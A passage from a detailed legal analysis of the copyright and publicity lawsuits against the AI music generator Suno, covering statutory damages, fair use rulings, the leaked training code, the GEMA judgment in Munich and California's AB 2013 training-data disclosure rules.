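| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

The maximum damages for both suits are about $9.1 billion, well above Suno's June valuation of $5.4 billion. To get more than $30,000 a work, the labels must prove that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. They quote an early investor, Antonio Rodriguez, who told *Rolling Stone* that Suno needed to make its product "without the constraints" of deals with labels. The quote shows that a backer understood the legal risk, but not that Suno thought it was breaking the law. Suno can also point out that two federal judges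 have since found AI training to be fair use.

Suno also pleads innocent infringement, which can reduce statutory damages. US law gives that plea little or no weight if the defendant had access to copies carrying a copyright notice. This may be why UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment mention in their complaint that their YouTube uploads show the ℗ symbol. Suno could answer that text on a web page is not a notice on the recording itself.

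Past awards and settlements vary widely. In 2009 a jury in the same Massachusetts court awarded $22,500 a song against Joel Tenenbaum, a student who had shared 30 songs online. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, nearly $100,000 a work, but an appeals court threw out the award. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 a book. For 60,202 recordings, the Tenenbaum rate would give $1.35 billion and the Anthropic rate about $181 million. Even the lower sum would be a serious cost for Suno, which raised a little over $400 million in June.

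The number of works could also fall. Suno says copyright claims are "work-specific", so every recording with a gap in its ownership records or a faulty registration would be excluded. An argument for counting each album as one work is less likely to succeed. The statute treats a compilation as a single work, and some courts have therefore allowed only one award per album, but the appeals court that covers Massachusetts has asked whether each part has its own economic value. Songs that people stream and buy individually should pass that test.

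### Earlier rulings on AI training

Fair use has four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Judges weigh them together, with no fixed formula. Suno has the burden of proving fair use.

Two California judges ruled on generative AI in the same week of June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He called the use "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. A use is transformative if it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. But Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books, and the company settled before a trial on that issue.

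Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many cases, because AI models can flood the market with competing works. The writers suing Meta lost because they offered almost no evidence of this. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the decision in a slide, writing that training is "usually not fair use" and that Meta won "due to poor lawyering".

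Suno told the court in June that these two judges had declared training "a quintessential transformative use". That reasonably summarises how both treated the first factor, but it leaves out Chhabria's view that a transformative use can still be illegal if it harms the market enough.

The first decision from a US appeals court, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) concerned a legal search engine that Ross had trained on questions written from Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court decisions. The court held that the use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". The decision does not bind the Massachusetts court, but Saylor is likely to consider it.

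Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's system did not generate anything, used works of low creativity and competed directly with the source. Only the first of these differences clearly helps Suno, because songs are much more creative than headnotes and the labels say that Suno competes with them too.

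Suno should worry more that Ross lost even though its search engine never showed anyone a headnote. The search engine returned passages from court decisions, which anyone may copy. Suno therefore can't win just by showing that its songs contain nothing from the labels' recordings.

The next ruling may come in California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee held a daylong fair use hearing on 21 October, and Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to the defence. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had apparently not ruled on fair use by early December.

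### Purpose

According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno's first defence is that it copied recordings only in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make a new product. Older cases support this defence. In 1992 an appeals court allowed the game maker Accolade to copy Sega's code to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Suno can argue that it likewise copied songs to learn how music works, and that its users then make new songs.

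The labels call Suno's use of their recordings "quintessentially commercial" and say that its output serves the same purpose as the recordings, which is to entertain listeners. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph. The portrait and the photograph both served to illustrate stories about Prince, and that shared commercial purpose counted against fair use.

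The labels' position is stronger here than the authors' was in the California cases. Claude and Meta's Llama can write a novel, but people also use them to write code, translate and answer questions, whereas Suno only makes music. Still, a birthday song about someone's cat serves a purpose that no recording in the labels' catalogues does, and Suno will probably offer evidence that many of its users make songs of this kind.

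### Where the copies came from

Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the labels' stream-ripping allegations may make it easier to defeat the fair use defence. The best support for this is Judge Alsup's decision, which treated Anthropic's acquisition of pirated books as a separate use that needed its own justification and did not accept later training as one.

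Suno has two good answers. The first is that YouTube is not a pirate library, and the labels themselves put many of these recordings there for the public to hear. The second is that Meta took books from pirate libraries and still won on fair use for training. The Supreme Court has expressed doubt about whether a defendant's bad faith matters to fair use at all.

Suno would find it harder to defend copying recordings that it never used. The labels allege that only "a portion" of what Suno copied became training data. If so, Suno can't use training to justify copying the rest, and its position would be closer to Anthropic's with its library. Suno could argue that it needed to collect more than it used to filter out bad files, but that would justify a short period of sorting better than years of storage.

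### The nature of the works and the amount copied

The second factor favours the labels, because commercial music is highly creative. Suno's best reply is that it wanted to learn things nobody owns, such as how a bass line fits a drum pattern. This factor rarely decides a case, and both California developers won even though it weighed against them.

On the third factor, the labels point out that Suno copied entire songs, including what they call the "key expressive features". Suno can argue that a model has to process whole songs to learn how they develop, and that the court should consider how much reaches the public. Courts have accepted this kind of argument. Even in Ross, the trial judge found for the developer on the second and third factors but against it on the other two, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains.

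Memorisation could change this. The labels say Suno's models are "overfitted", meaning they fit so closely to their training data that they repeat parts of it. The producer tags are some evidence for that. For now the labels do not claim that any output infringes their copyrights, but they have reserved the right to if discovery shows that outputs "recapture" parts of their recordings. Proof that the models often repeat parts of recordings would also weaken Suno's case on the first and fourth factors.

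### Harm to the market

One of the two main kinds of harm the labels claim is lost licence fees. Both California judges rejected this argument for books as circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if the law requires permission, which is what the court has to decide. However, the trial judge in Ross did count the effect on a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

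The labels can at least show that a market for licensing music for AI training exists. Warner has licensed Suno, and Universal and Warner have licensed Udio. Suno can answer that these deals also settled lawsuits, and that its own deal with Warner covers artists' voices and names, so the price is weak evidence of what training alone is worth.

The other kind of harm is market dilution, the theory that Chhabria favoured. On this view, the volume of AI music hurts the labels even if no generated song resembles any of theirs. Chhabria named songs among the works that AI could produce in endless amounts. Alsup had rejected the theory two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

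Dilution should be easier to demonstrate for music than for books because of how streaming services pay. Most divide a pool of money according to each owner's share of streams. Suppose a service has $1,000,000 to divide among 1,000,000 streams, of which 600,000 are of the labels' songs. The labels receive $600,000. If listeners then play 50,000 AI songs on top of that and the pool stays the same, the labels' payment becomes:

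$1,000,000 × 600,000 ÷ 1,050,000 ≈ $571,429

They lose about $28,600 even though people played their songs just as often. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how many people listen to AI music. According to PayAuthors, the labels' second complaint cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. Uploads are a poor measure of harm because a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool.

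Suno's best argument is that copyright does not protect anyone from competition from new music. A new human band takes a share of the royalty pool in the same way. US law also lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, provided they don't copy the recorded sounds themselves. Suno can argue that if a sound-alike is legal, competition from it shouldn't count as harm. The labels can reply that a human imitator does not need to copy millions of recordings first, and that the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of that copying on their market.

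The evidence may be awkward for the labels. They have agreed to produce royalty and listening data from eleven streaming and social media services for the original 560 recordings, many of them famous. Someone who wants to hear Chuck Berry is unlikely to settle for a Suno song, so harm may be hardest to find in sales of the biggest hits. Background music for studying or shops is easier to replace. The labels would do better to rely on the payment pool, which affects both hits and obscure tracks.

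The fourth factor will probably decide the case. The labels can point to a product that competes with theirs, a working licence market and a payment system that allows dilution to be measured in money. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could point to much less. But no US appeals court has yet accepted dilution as a reason to reject fair use for generative AI, and Saylor could follow Alsup.

### Copyright misuse and unclean hands

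Suno also accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. It has made this argument since August 2024, when Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al* reported that Suno and Udio expected the lawsuits to fail because of the labels' "monopolistic hold" on the industry.

Suno bases two defences on the accusation, copyright misuse and unclean hands. Copyright misuse prevents an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to control something the copyright doesn't cover, for example by forbidding licensees to develop competing products. Unclean hands lets a court refuse to help someone who has acted unfairly in the same matter. It is mainly a defence against injunctions and is less effective against damages.

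Both look weak on what is public so far. A copyright owner can normally refuse a licence, so Suno would need evidence of something more, such as an agreement among the labels on whom to license. Their recent behaviour does not suggest one. Warner settled with Suno while Universal and Sony continued to sue, and Universal made a deal with Udio while Sony filed a second suit against it. The appeals court for Massachusetts also said in 2005 that it had not yet recognised copyright misuse as a defence.

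### What the leak added

The leak probably added little to the labels' case, although Music Business Worldwide described it in July as "potentially strengthening" that case. When the hacker broke in, on about 25 November 2025, the labels' experts had already been scanning the training data for three weeks. They had the audio, which is much better evidence of copying than a list of nine datasets.

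The labels do not seem to have needed the leak for their complaints. In their amended complaint of 25 August, they base their account of the YouTube downloads on Suno's answers in discovery and on the evidence that music publishers gave *Billboard*. They say they also identified the 60,202 recordings in the second suit through discovery. The amended complaint is weak evidence of their view of the leak, because they first proposed the amendment in September 2025 and left some parts out of date, such as the $500 million valuation of Suno.

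The leak could have helped the labels check Suno's disclosures. If the stolen code named a dataset that Suno had not produced, they could have asked the court to order Suno to produce it. Most fact discovery was due to stay open until 30 September, eleven weeks after 404 Media's article. There is no public sign that the labels found anything missing.

The theft alone would probably not stop the labels from using the stolen files as evidence. The constitutional rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence restricts the government, not private parties. In a civil case, a party that had no part in a theft can usually offer the stolen material. Judges are stricter if the party paid for or encouraged the hack, or if the files include confidential advice from lawyers.

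Courts can restrict the use of hacked documents in a lawsuit. In 2016 a federal judge in Missouri barred customers who were suing the dating site Ashley Madison from using its hacked documents, or news articles that quoted them, in their complaint. The company said the documents included communications with its lawyers. The code and dataset totals that 404 Media quoted are technical records, so the labels would have a better argument for using them. Suno could still ask the court to keep trade secrets sealed, and a lawyer who took files directly from the hacker could face a trade secret claim.

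The labels would also have to show that the files were genuine, and an anonymous hacker is unlikely to testify. A news article is second-hand evidence of what a file contains. The file itself is more useful, because a comment that a Suno programmer wrote as part of the job generally counts as the company's own statement and can be used against it. The labels could most simply avoid any argument about the hacker's copy by demanding the original files from Suno in discovery.

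## Claims by publishers, musicians, Jamendo and GEMA

Universal and Sony are suing Suno over recordings, while most of the other claimants own compositions. A song usually has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and words, and normally belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers a particular recording and normally belongs to the performer or a label. Sony owns Johnny Cash's recording of "Ring of Fire", and the publisher Reservoir says it controls the composition. If Suno copied that recording, it copied both works, and each company could sue over the same file.

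The difference also affects claims about the songs Suno generates. US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, but releasing a new version of a protected melody requires a licence. A Suno song with the tune of "Ring of Fire" and a different voice could infringe Reservoir's copyright without infringing Sony's.

### Reservoir

Reservoir Media Management, a New York company, and two British affiliates sued Suno on 21 October 2026 in the federal court for northern California. According to Rijo, the suit covers 1,050 compositions, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now", Miles Davis's "So What" and "Papa Don't Preach", which Madonna recorded. Reservoir says it owns or exclusively controls all of the US copyright in each song. This avoids a common problem in publishing, where a song's co-writers may each have a different publisher.

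Reservoir alleges that Suno copied the songs for training, circumvented technical protections and removed copyright management information, meaning details such as the title and the songwriters' names. It seeks $157.5 million on the copyright claim, the maximum of $150,000 for each song. PayAuthors cites press reports of about $186 million in all. That total fits the legal maximums for the other two claims, which are $25,000 for each removal of information and $2,500 for each act of circumvention:

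1,050 × ($150,000 + $25,000 + $2,500) = $186,375,000

To win its copyright claim, Reservoir must show that Suno copied its songs. Unlike the labels, Reservoir has not searched the training data, so it relies on Suno's 2024 statement that the company used "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Reservoir calls it "a near certainty" that its songs were among them.

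The suit refers often to the leaked code, but the code does little to prove that Suno copied particular recordings, because the published extracts contain totals and no song titles. YouTube Music advertises more than 100 million songs. If Suno had picked its two million clips at random from that catalogue, the chance that it had any particular recording would be about 2%.

The odds are much better for a publisher, because any version of a song contains the composition. If 50 recordings of a song exist, the chance that a random 2% sample includes at least one is:

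1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Suno probably did not choose songs at random, and a program that started with well-known artists would have reached Joni Mitchell early. Reservoir is therefore probably right about most of its famous songs, though Suno's own statement is better evidence for this than the leak.

The leak matters more to the claims about how Suno got the music. According to PayAuthors' summary, Reservoir accuses Suno of ripping songs from YouTube with yt-dlp and of scraping streaming and lyrics services with Bright Data's proxies and unblocking tools. Suno has admitted using yt-dlp, so Reservoir doesn't need the leak to show that. The Bright Data allegation does depend on the leak, but Reservoir, like Gerencia, also says the tools got past logins and paywalls, which 404 Media did not say.

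The claim about copyright information could bring up to $26.25 million, ten times as much as the circumvention claim. Suno's statement that it doesn't use artist names in its training metadata may help Reservoir, because someone must have left the names out. But Reservoir also has to show that Suno knew, or had reason to know, that omitting them would conceal or assist infringement. A developer might instead omit names to stop users from asking for imitations. Suno could also argue that YouTube shows the credits on the page and that saving the audio alone removes nothing from the file.

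At this early stage, a news report about leaked code can help a plaintiff avoid dismissal. Reservoir will later need Suno's own records, and the leak lets it ask for "ytm_tagged" or "genius_hq" by name. Without those names, a request for training data would have to be much vaguer, and Suno could object that it was too broad.

The leak could also weaken Reservoir's case under the three-year time limit, because some of the code appears to date from 2023. Reservoir would be too late for anything Suno copied before 21 October 2023 if the court counted from the date of copying. The suit would probably be in time if the court instead counted from when Reservoir could have discovered the copying, since Suno first described its training data in August 2024.

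### Other publishers

Reservoir's lawyer, Richard Busch, had already filed similar suits for Round Hill and Gerencia 360 Music. Round Hill's suit names 500 compositions. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* explains that the $1 billion headline figure is a projection that depends on Round Hill adding thousands more works.

Gerencia 360 Music (2026) says it controls both compositions and recordings. Interspace Music's *Gerencia 360 Sues Suno and Bright Data Over Copyright Infringement* reports a claim of more than $165 million over 444 works. Copyright damages for 444 works can't exceed $66.6 million, so other claims must account for the rest. They probably included one against Bright Data, which is no longer a defendant. Round Hill had sought $75 million from Bright Data.

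Two more suits followed on 6 November. The companies that control Elvis Presley's name and image sued together with several music publishers, and Eight Mile Style, which publishes many of Eminem's songs, sued separately with an affiliate. Eminem himself is not a plaintiff, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026).

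| Plaintiff | Works named | Maximum for copyright alone | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Hill | 500 | $75.0 million | Up to $1 billion, if it adds more works |
| Gerencia 360 | 444 | $66.6 million | Over $165 million |
| Reservoir | 1,050 | $157.5 million | About $186 million |
| Presley rights holders | 859 | $128.9 million | Part of a joint total of "hundreds of millions" |
| Eight Mile Style | 269 | $40.4 million | $47.7 million |

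Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* gives the joint figure for the two November suits. If the Presley publishers used Reservoir's formula, they would be seeking about $152 million, bringing the joint total to about $200 million. These sums assume that the plaintiffs prove infringement of every work and that the court awards the maximum.

In *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis written by ChatGPT that lists "alleged leaked source code" among the evidence behind the November complaints. The figure of 859 works also comes from this analysis. An AI-written summary is a weak source for a legal filing, but its count of 269 Eminem songs matches the one in The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026).

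Eight Mile Style amended its complaint later in November, and reports disagree about what it added. Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, describes 108 more songs that Suno allegedly used for training. Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026) describes 108 examples of AI-generated songs that echo 26 of the publisher's works. Zazoom's account is probably right, because Klein says the sum sought stayed at $47.7 million. Reservoir's formula gives that amount for 269 songs, and another 108 songs would have raised it to about $66.9 million.

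How much these examples prove depends on the prompts. If the publisher entered Eminem's lyrics and Suno's output repeated them, the match is not evidence of what Suno was trained on. Lyrics that were not in the prompt would be much stronger evidence. This problem is particularly difficult with rap, because the lyrics make up so much of the composition and there may be little melody to compare.

### Jamendo

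Jamendo dropped its suit against Suno on 13 August 2026, about six weeks after filing it. Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reports that Jamendo gave no reason and did not mention a settlement. It can bring the same claims again.

The suit concerned the MTG-Jamendo dataset, the selection of about 55,600 tracks that Jamendo provided to the Barcelona researchers. According to its download page, the dataset is only for non-commercial research, and any other use requires Jamendo's permission. Jamendo (2026) accused Suno of infringing copyright in the dataset and in individual tracks, breaking the licence and the website's terms, and enriching itself unfairly. Jamendo also brought a claim under Massachusetts law on unfair business practices.

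Jamendo's evidence predated the leak by three years. When Suno released Bark in 2023, a public table of the model's training data listed about 919 hours from Jamendo. Jamendo says it approached Suno about a licence in early 2025 and got no reply. That September it sent an invoice, which Suno acknowledged but did not pay.

The size of the dataset's files offers a closer check on the leaked figure of 3,726 hours than the track count did. Create with AI's *The MTG-Jamendo Dataset* lists 508 gigabytes of audio. Bogdanov, in *The MTG-Jamendo dataset for music auto-tagging*, describes the files as full songs at 320 kilobits per second. If a gigabyte is a billion bytes, the playing time is:

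508,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 320,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3,528 hours

Many computers use a slightly larger gigabyte, which would give 3,788 hours. The leaked figure lies between the two, so Suno very probably had all or nearly all of the dataset. The 919 hours listed for Bark would be about a quarter of it.

The match suggests that Suno used the download meant for researchers and did not need to scrape Jamendo's website. If so, the dispute is mostly about the licence. Suno could argue that some musicians released their tracks under licences that allow commercial use, though Jamendo had listed tracks for which it claimed exclusive commercial rights.

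Jamendo's case had weaknesses that the leak could not fix. Jamendo registered the dataset with the US Copyright Office on 17 June 2026, 12 days before suing and years after Suno's alleged copying. That was probably too late for statutory damages, so Jamendo would have had to prove its losses or Suno's profits. In part of the complaint, Jamendo also accuses Suno of training "Fugatto and Audio Flamingo", which are Nvidia's models. Jamendo had sued Nvidia a week earlier and seems to have reused the text.

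ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA hit with 8th copyright suit* (2026) puts Jamendo's demand in the Nvidia case at about €17.8 million, or $20.3 million. Since both cases concern the same dataset, the figure gives some idea of what Jamendo thinks commercial use is worth. That is about €320 a track, far below the statutory maximum the publishers want for each song. Jamendo amended its complaint against Suno in late July, after the leak, but withdrew the case before Suno answered.

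### Independent musicians

In the class action led by the country musician Tony Justice, the plaintiffs object to the copying of their recordings and to the songs Suno generates from its training. The copying claim raises much the same fair use question as the labels' case, but on behalf of musicians who could rarely afford to sue alone. Suno mainly defends its outputs by arguing that they contain nothing like a sample. This is a good defence against claims over recordings, but it wouldn't help if an output reproduced a song's melody or lyrics.

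Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), brought for another group of independent artists, states that its claims do not depend on whether an output matches any one work. The artists object to the copying itself and to Suno's keeping a library of unauthorised copies. The suit, filed in October 2025, nine months before the leak, also alleged that Suno had collected lyrics from Genius through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The leaked files confirm that Suno had lyrics from Genius but do not show whether it took them from the site or the archive.

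The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, sued Suno in New York in May 2026 through its company, Poseidon Wave Media. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that the case covered 236 recordings and compositions, and that the duo said Suno had "nearly eliminated" its licensing income. That could have been useful evidence of market harm, since film-makers and advertisers can easily replace ambient music with generated music. But the court dismissed the case in the summer, before ruling on the evidence, and the company cannot bring it again.

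### Claims over voices

Copyright does not protect a voice, but many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the best-known case on voices, from 1988, Bette Midler had refused to sing in a Ford advertisement, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had a licence for the song, and the imitation did not copy Midler's recording, but an appeals court in California ruled that she could sue.

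The songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery and other musicians rely on this kind of right in the class action they filed against Suno on 31 August 2026, which the judge has allowed to continue. Because they do not claim copyright infringement, a fair use ruling for Suno in the labels' case would not defeat their suit. Suno could still argue that a song in someone's style is protected speech, or that the musicians' claims are really copyright claims, which can't be brought under state law. The leak is of limited use to the musicians because their case depends much more on what Suno's songs sound like and how the company sells the service than on where it got the recordings.

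The Presley suit makes both identity and copyright claims. It relies partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against unauthorised imitation of a person's voice or likeness, including by AI. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets.

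The publishers are suing over 859 compositions, some of which have little to do with Presley. Hetzscholdt mentions "Let's Twist Again", a Chubby Checker hit. Presley recorded for RCA, now part of Sony, so one Suno song that resembles a Presley record could lead to separate claims from a publisher, a label and his estate.

Part of the ELVIS Act covers technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. That description fits a program sold as an Elvis imitator better than a general song generator. The plaintiffs have a better chance under the parts that cover commercial use and distribution of an imitation, if their examples do sound like Presley.

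The plaintiffs say that users can get Elvis Presley's voice by naming him. Suno told the ABA Journal that "we do not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs". Even if a name got through, a matching voice would not prove that Suno had trained on recordings labelled "Elvis Presley", because the language model that expands each prompt could have turned the name into a description such as "1950s rock and roll, deep male voice". The instructions that the language model sends to the music model would show which explanation is right, and the plaintiffs can ask for them.

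### GEMA in Munich

GEMA is the only one of these claimants to have won a judgment. According to its *Court rules in favour of music creators*, the society represents over 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers in Germany and sued on 21 January 2025. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 31 July 2026.

The case concerned six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that GEMA did not sue over the lyrics. This helped GEMA show what the model had memorised.

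GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Some of the resulting songs had recognisably the same music as the originals. The court reasoned that the tunes must have come from the model, since the prompts had not supplied them. Suno kept copies of its models on servers in Germany, so the court held that it was making unauthorised copies of the songs there.

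Suno argued that its models store only general patterns and that GEMA had produced the similarities with complex, repeatedly refined prompts. The number of attempts gives this objection some weight. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 identical prompts and "Big in Japan" took 124, while the other four songs took between 4 and 14.

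Chance is still a poor explanation. Suppose a melody has 12 notes and each note after the first could be any of three. That makes 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible melodies, and 176 random attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a particular one. Real melodies are more predictable, but a whole chorus has many more than 12 notes. The songs that took only a few attempts are even stronger evidence against chance.

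The court reasoned that the model gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same input, and that outputs differ because of the random selection that follows. It treated a melody stored in those probabilities as a copy, comparing it to a song compressed as an MP3. This is the most disputed part of the judgment. Pinsent Masons notes that some copyright experts think a model holds only scattered information that it puts together when prompted. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images.

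GEMA lost one claim because of the repeated prompts. German law gives authors a separate right to make a work available at a time the user chooses. The judges held that a song that may take 176 attempts to appear doesn't meet that condition, but GEMA won on a broader right to communicate works to the public.

### A German court on US law

Suno trained its models in the US and argued that a Munich court could not judge that training. The court based its jurisdiction on a German statute that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer before the same court. Labels and publishers cannot use this rule, so the judgment does not allow everyone whose music Suno copied in the US to sue over that copying in Germany.

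The judges then had to decide which country's law applied to the training. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the EU's Rome II regulation applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, even if that country is outside the EU. For copying in the US, that meant US copyright law. German judges must establish foreign law themselves and can do so without an expert witness. In this case, they read the US statute and court decisions, partly with help from the Max Planck Institute's library in Munich.

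The Munich court rejected Suno's fair use defence, mainly because Suno's songs closely resembled the originals, a problem that Anthropic and Meta had not faced in California. The court also held that downloading from YouTube had broken section 1201, and it used that finding as evidence of bad faith.

The ruling doesn't bind any US court, and an American judge may give little weight to a German court's reading of unsettled US law. GEMA's method is easier to use in other countries, because any publisher can enter its own lyrics into Suno and compare the resulting melodies with the originals, without a leak or access to the training data.

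The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training, storing them in its models and offering those models in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements since July 2023 and pay damages, but according to PPC Land these two orders cover only three of the songs and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus. The court has not set the amount of damages. It estimated the value of the whole dispute at €600,000, far less than the American claims. Suno would face a larger cost if GEMA could repeat the result for many more songs.

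The leak played no part in the judgment. The hearing took place on 9 March 2026, four months before 404 Media's article, and the court refused to admit briefs the parties sent in April and May. GEMA did not need the leak, because Suno had not disputed taking the songs from YouTube.

Suno said on the day of the ruling that it was considering an appeal. Music Business Worldwide reported the same after Gerencia filed its suit about a month later. In Germany, a party generally has one month to appeal after the court serves the full judgment. Suno has probably decided by now, but it does not appear to have announced its decision.

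Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, also sued Suno before the leak, filing in Copenhagen in November 2025 over songs by artists including Aqua and MØ. Koda can cite the Munich findings on memorisation, but the Danish court doesn't have to follow them, and the German statute that let the Munich court consider the US training doesn't apply in Denmark.

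## What Suno had to disclose about its training data

Most of the publishers and musicians suing Suno have had to guess whether it copied their songs. After the leak, a Suno spokesperson said in part that the company had already told the public what it trained on, pointing to a disclosure required by California law, Music Business Worldwide reported. The version on Suno's help pages does not list any websites, record companies or songs.

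### The disclosure

In that document, Suno lists four main sources for its models: content from its users, records of how people use the service, "certain other licensed content", and text that language models produced to accompany the audio. A feature that creates MIDI files (instructions for electronic instruments) also relies on publicly available instrument samples. Suno says it has collected data since 2023 and still does, and that it uses synthetic (AI-generated) data.

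The document doesn't mention YouTube or the open internet, even though the spokesperson said in July that Suno had trained on public files from third-party websites, "as we have stated in public filings and disclosures". The document has no date, so the spokesperson may have meant an earlier version. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, a separate document for speech models such as Bark, describes its sources in almost the same words as the spokesperson. It gives the amount as "millions of public audio files", much like the "tens of millions of public music audio files" that Music In Africa quoted from Suno. An earlier music disclosure probably used similar wording.

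The current text would suit the v6 models. Suno launched them on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. But Suno may have adopted the wording before that date. If the text is also meant to cover the older models, it leaves out the YouTube audio that Suno has admitted collecting for training.

Suno gives a little more detail about method in its speech disclosure, where it says that it does not create logins to collect data from sites that require them. The same rule for music would have kept Suno from collecting Deezer's full songs and Freesound's original files, but the statement covers only speech. The disclosure is vaguer about sources than a table of Bark's training data that was public in 2023, which named Jamendo and gave the number of hours. The disclosure also gives two dates for the start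 of collection, fall 2022 and spring 2023.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026 (Civil Code section 3111). They must do so again before offering Californians a new or substantially modified system. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid.

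Retraining or fine-tuning a model counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Small companies are not exempt. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and for defence systems offered only to a federal body.

The law lists twelve items, which come down to these:

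- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number and types of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered the data;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
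- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The answers can be very general, because the statute requires a "high-level summary" and lets developers give the number of data points in "general ranges". McConihe and Cohen (2026) write that it remains unclear how much detail each item needs. Popular AI notes that OpenAI and xAI also describe their data in broad categories, so Suno's answers are not unusually general.

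Suno's weakest answer is on copyright. The law requires it to disclose whether its datasets include protected material, and Suno says that they "may". It must know that they do, because it says it trains on music licensed from partners, and nobody needs a licence for music in the public domain. Suno also doesn't name those partners, although the law requires it to disclose "sources or owners" and it has announced several of the deals itself.

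AB 2013 sets no penalties, so it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses that law, which lets public prosecutors seek a court order and up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue under it only after losing money or property, so a musician who just finds Suno's disclosure too vague would struggle to bring a case.

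This reflects the law's focus on consumers. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted them to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence in the AI system", as quoted by Perkins Coie. Broad categories are of some use to a consumer comparing two song generators, but they don't help a songwriter find out whether a particular song was used in training.

### The European Union's summary

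The EU's AI Act has a similar but more detailed rule, meant partly for copyright owners. Companies that offer "general-purpose" AI models in the EU must publish a summary of the training content, using a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

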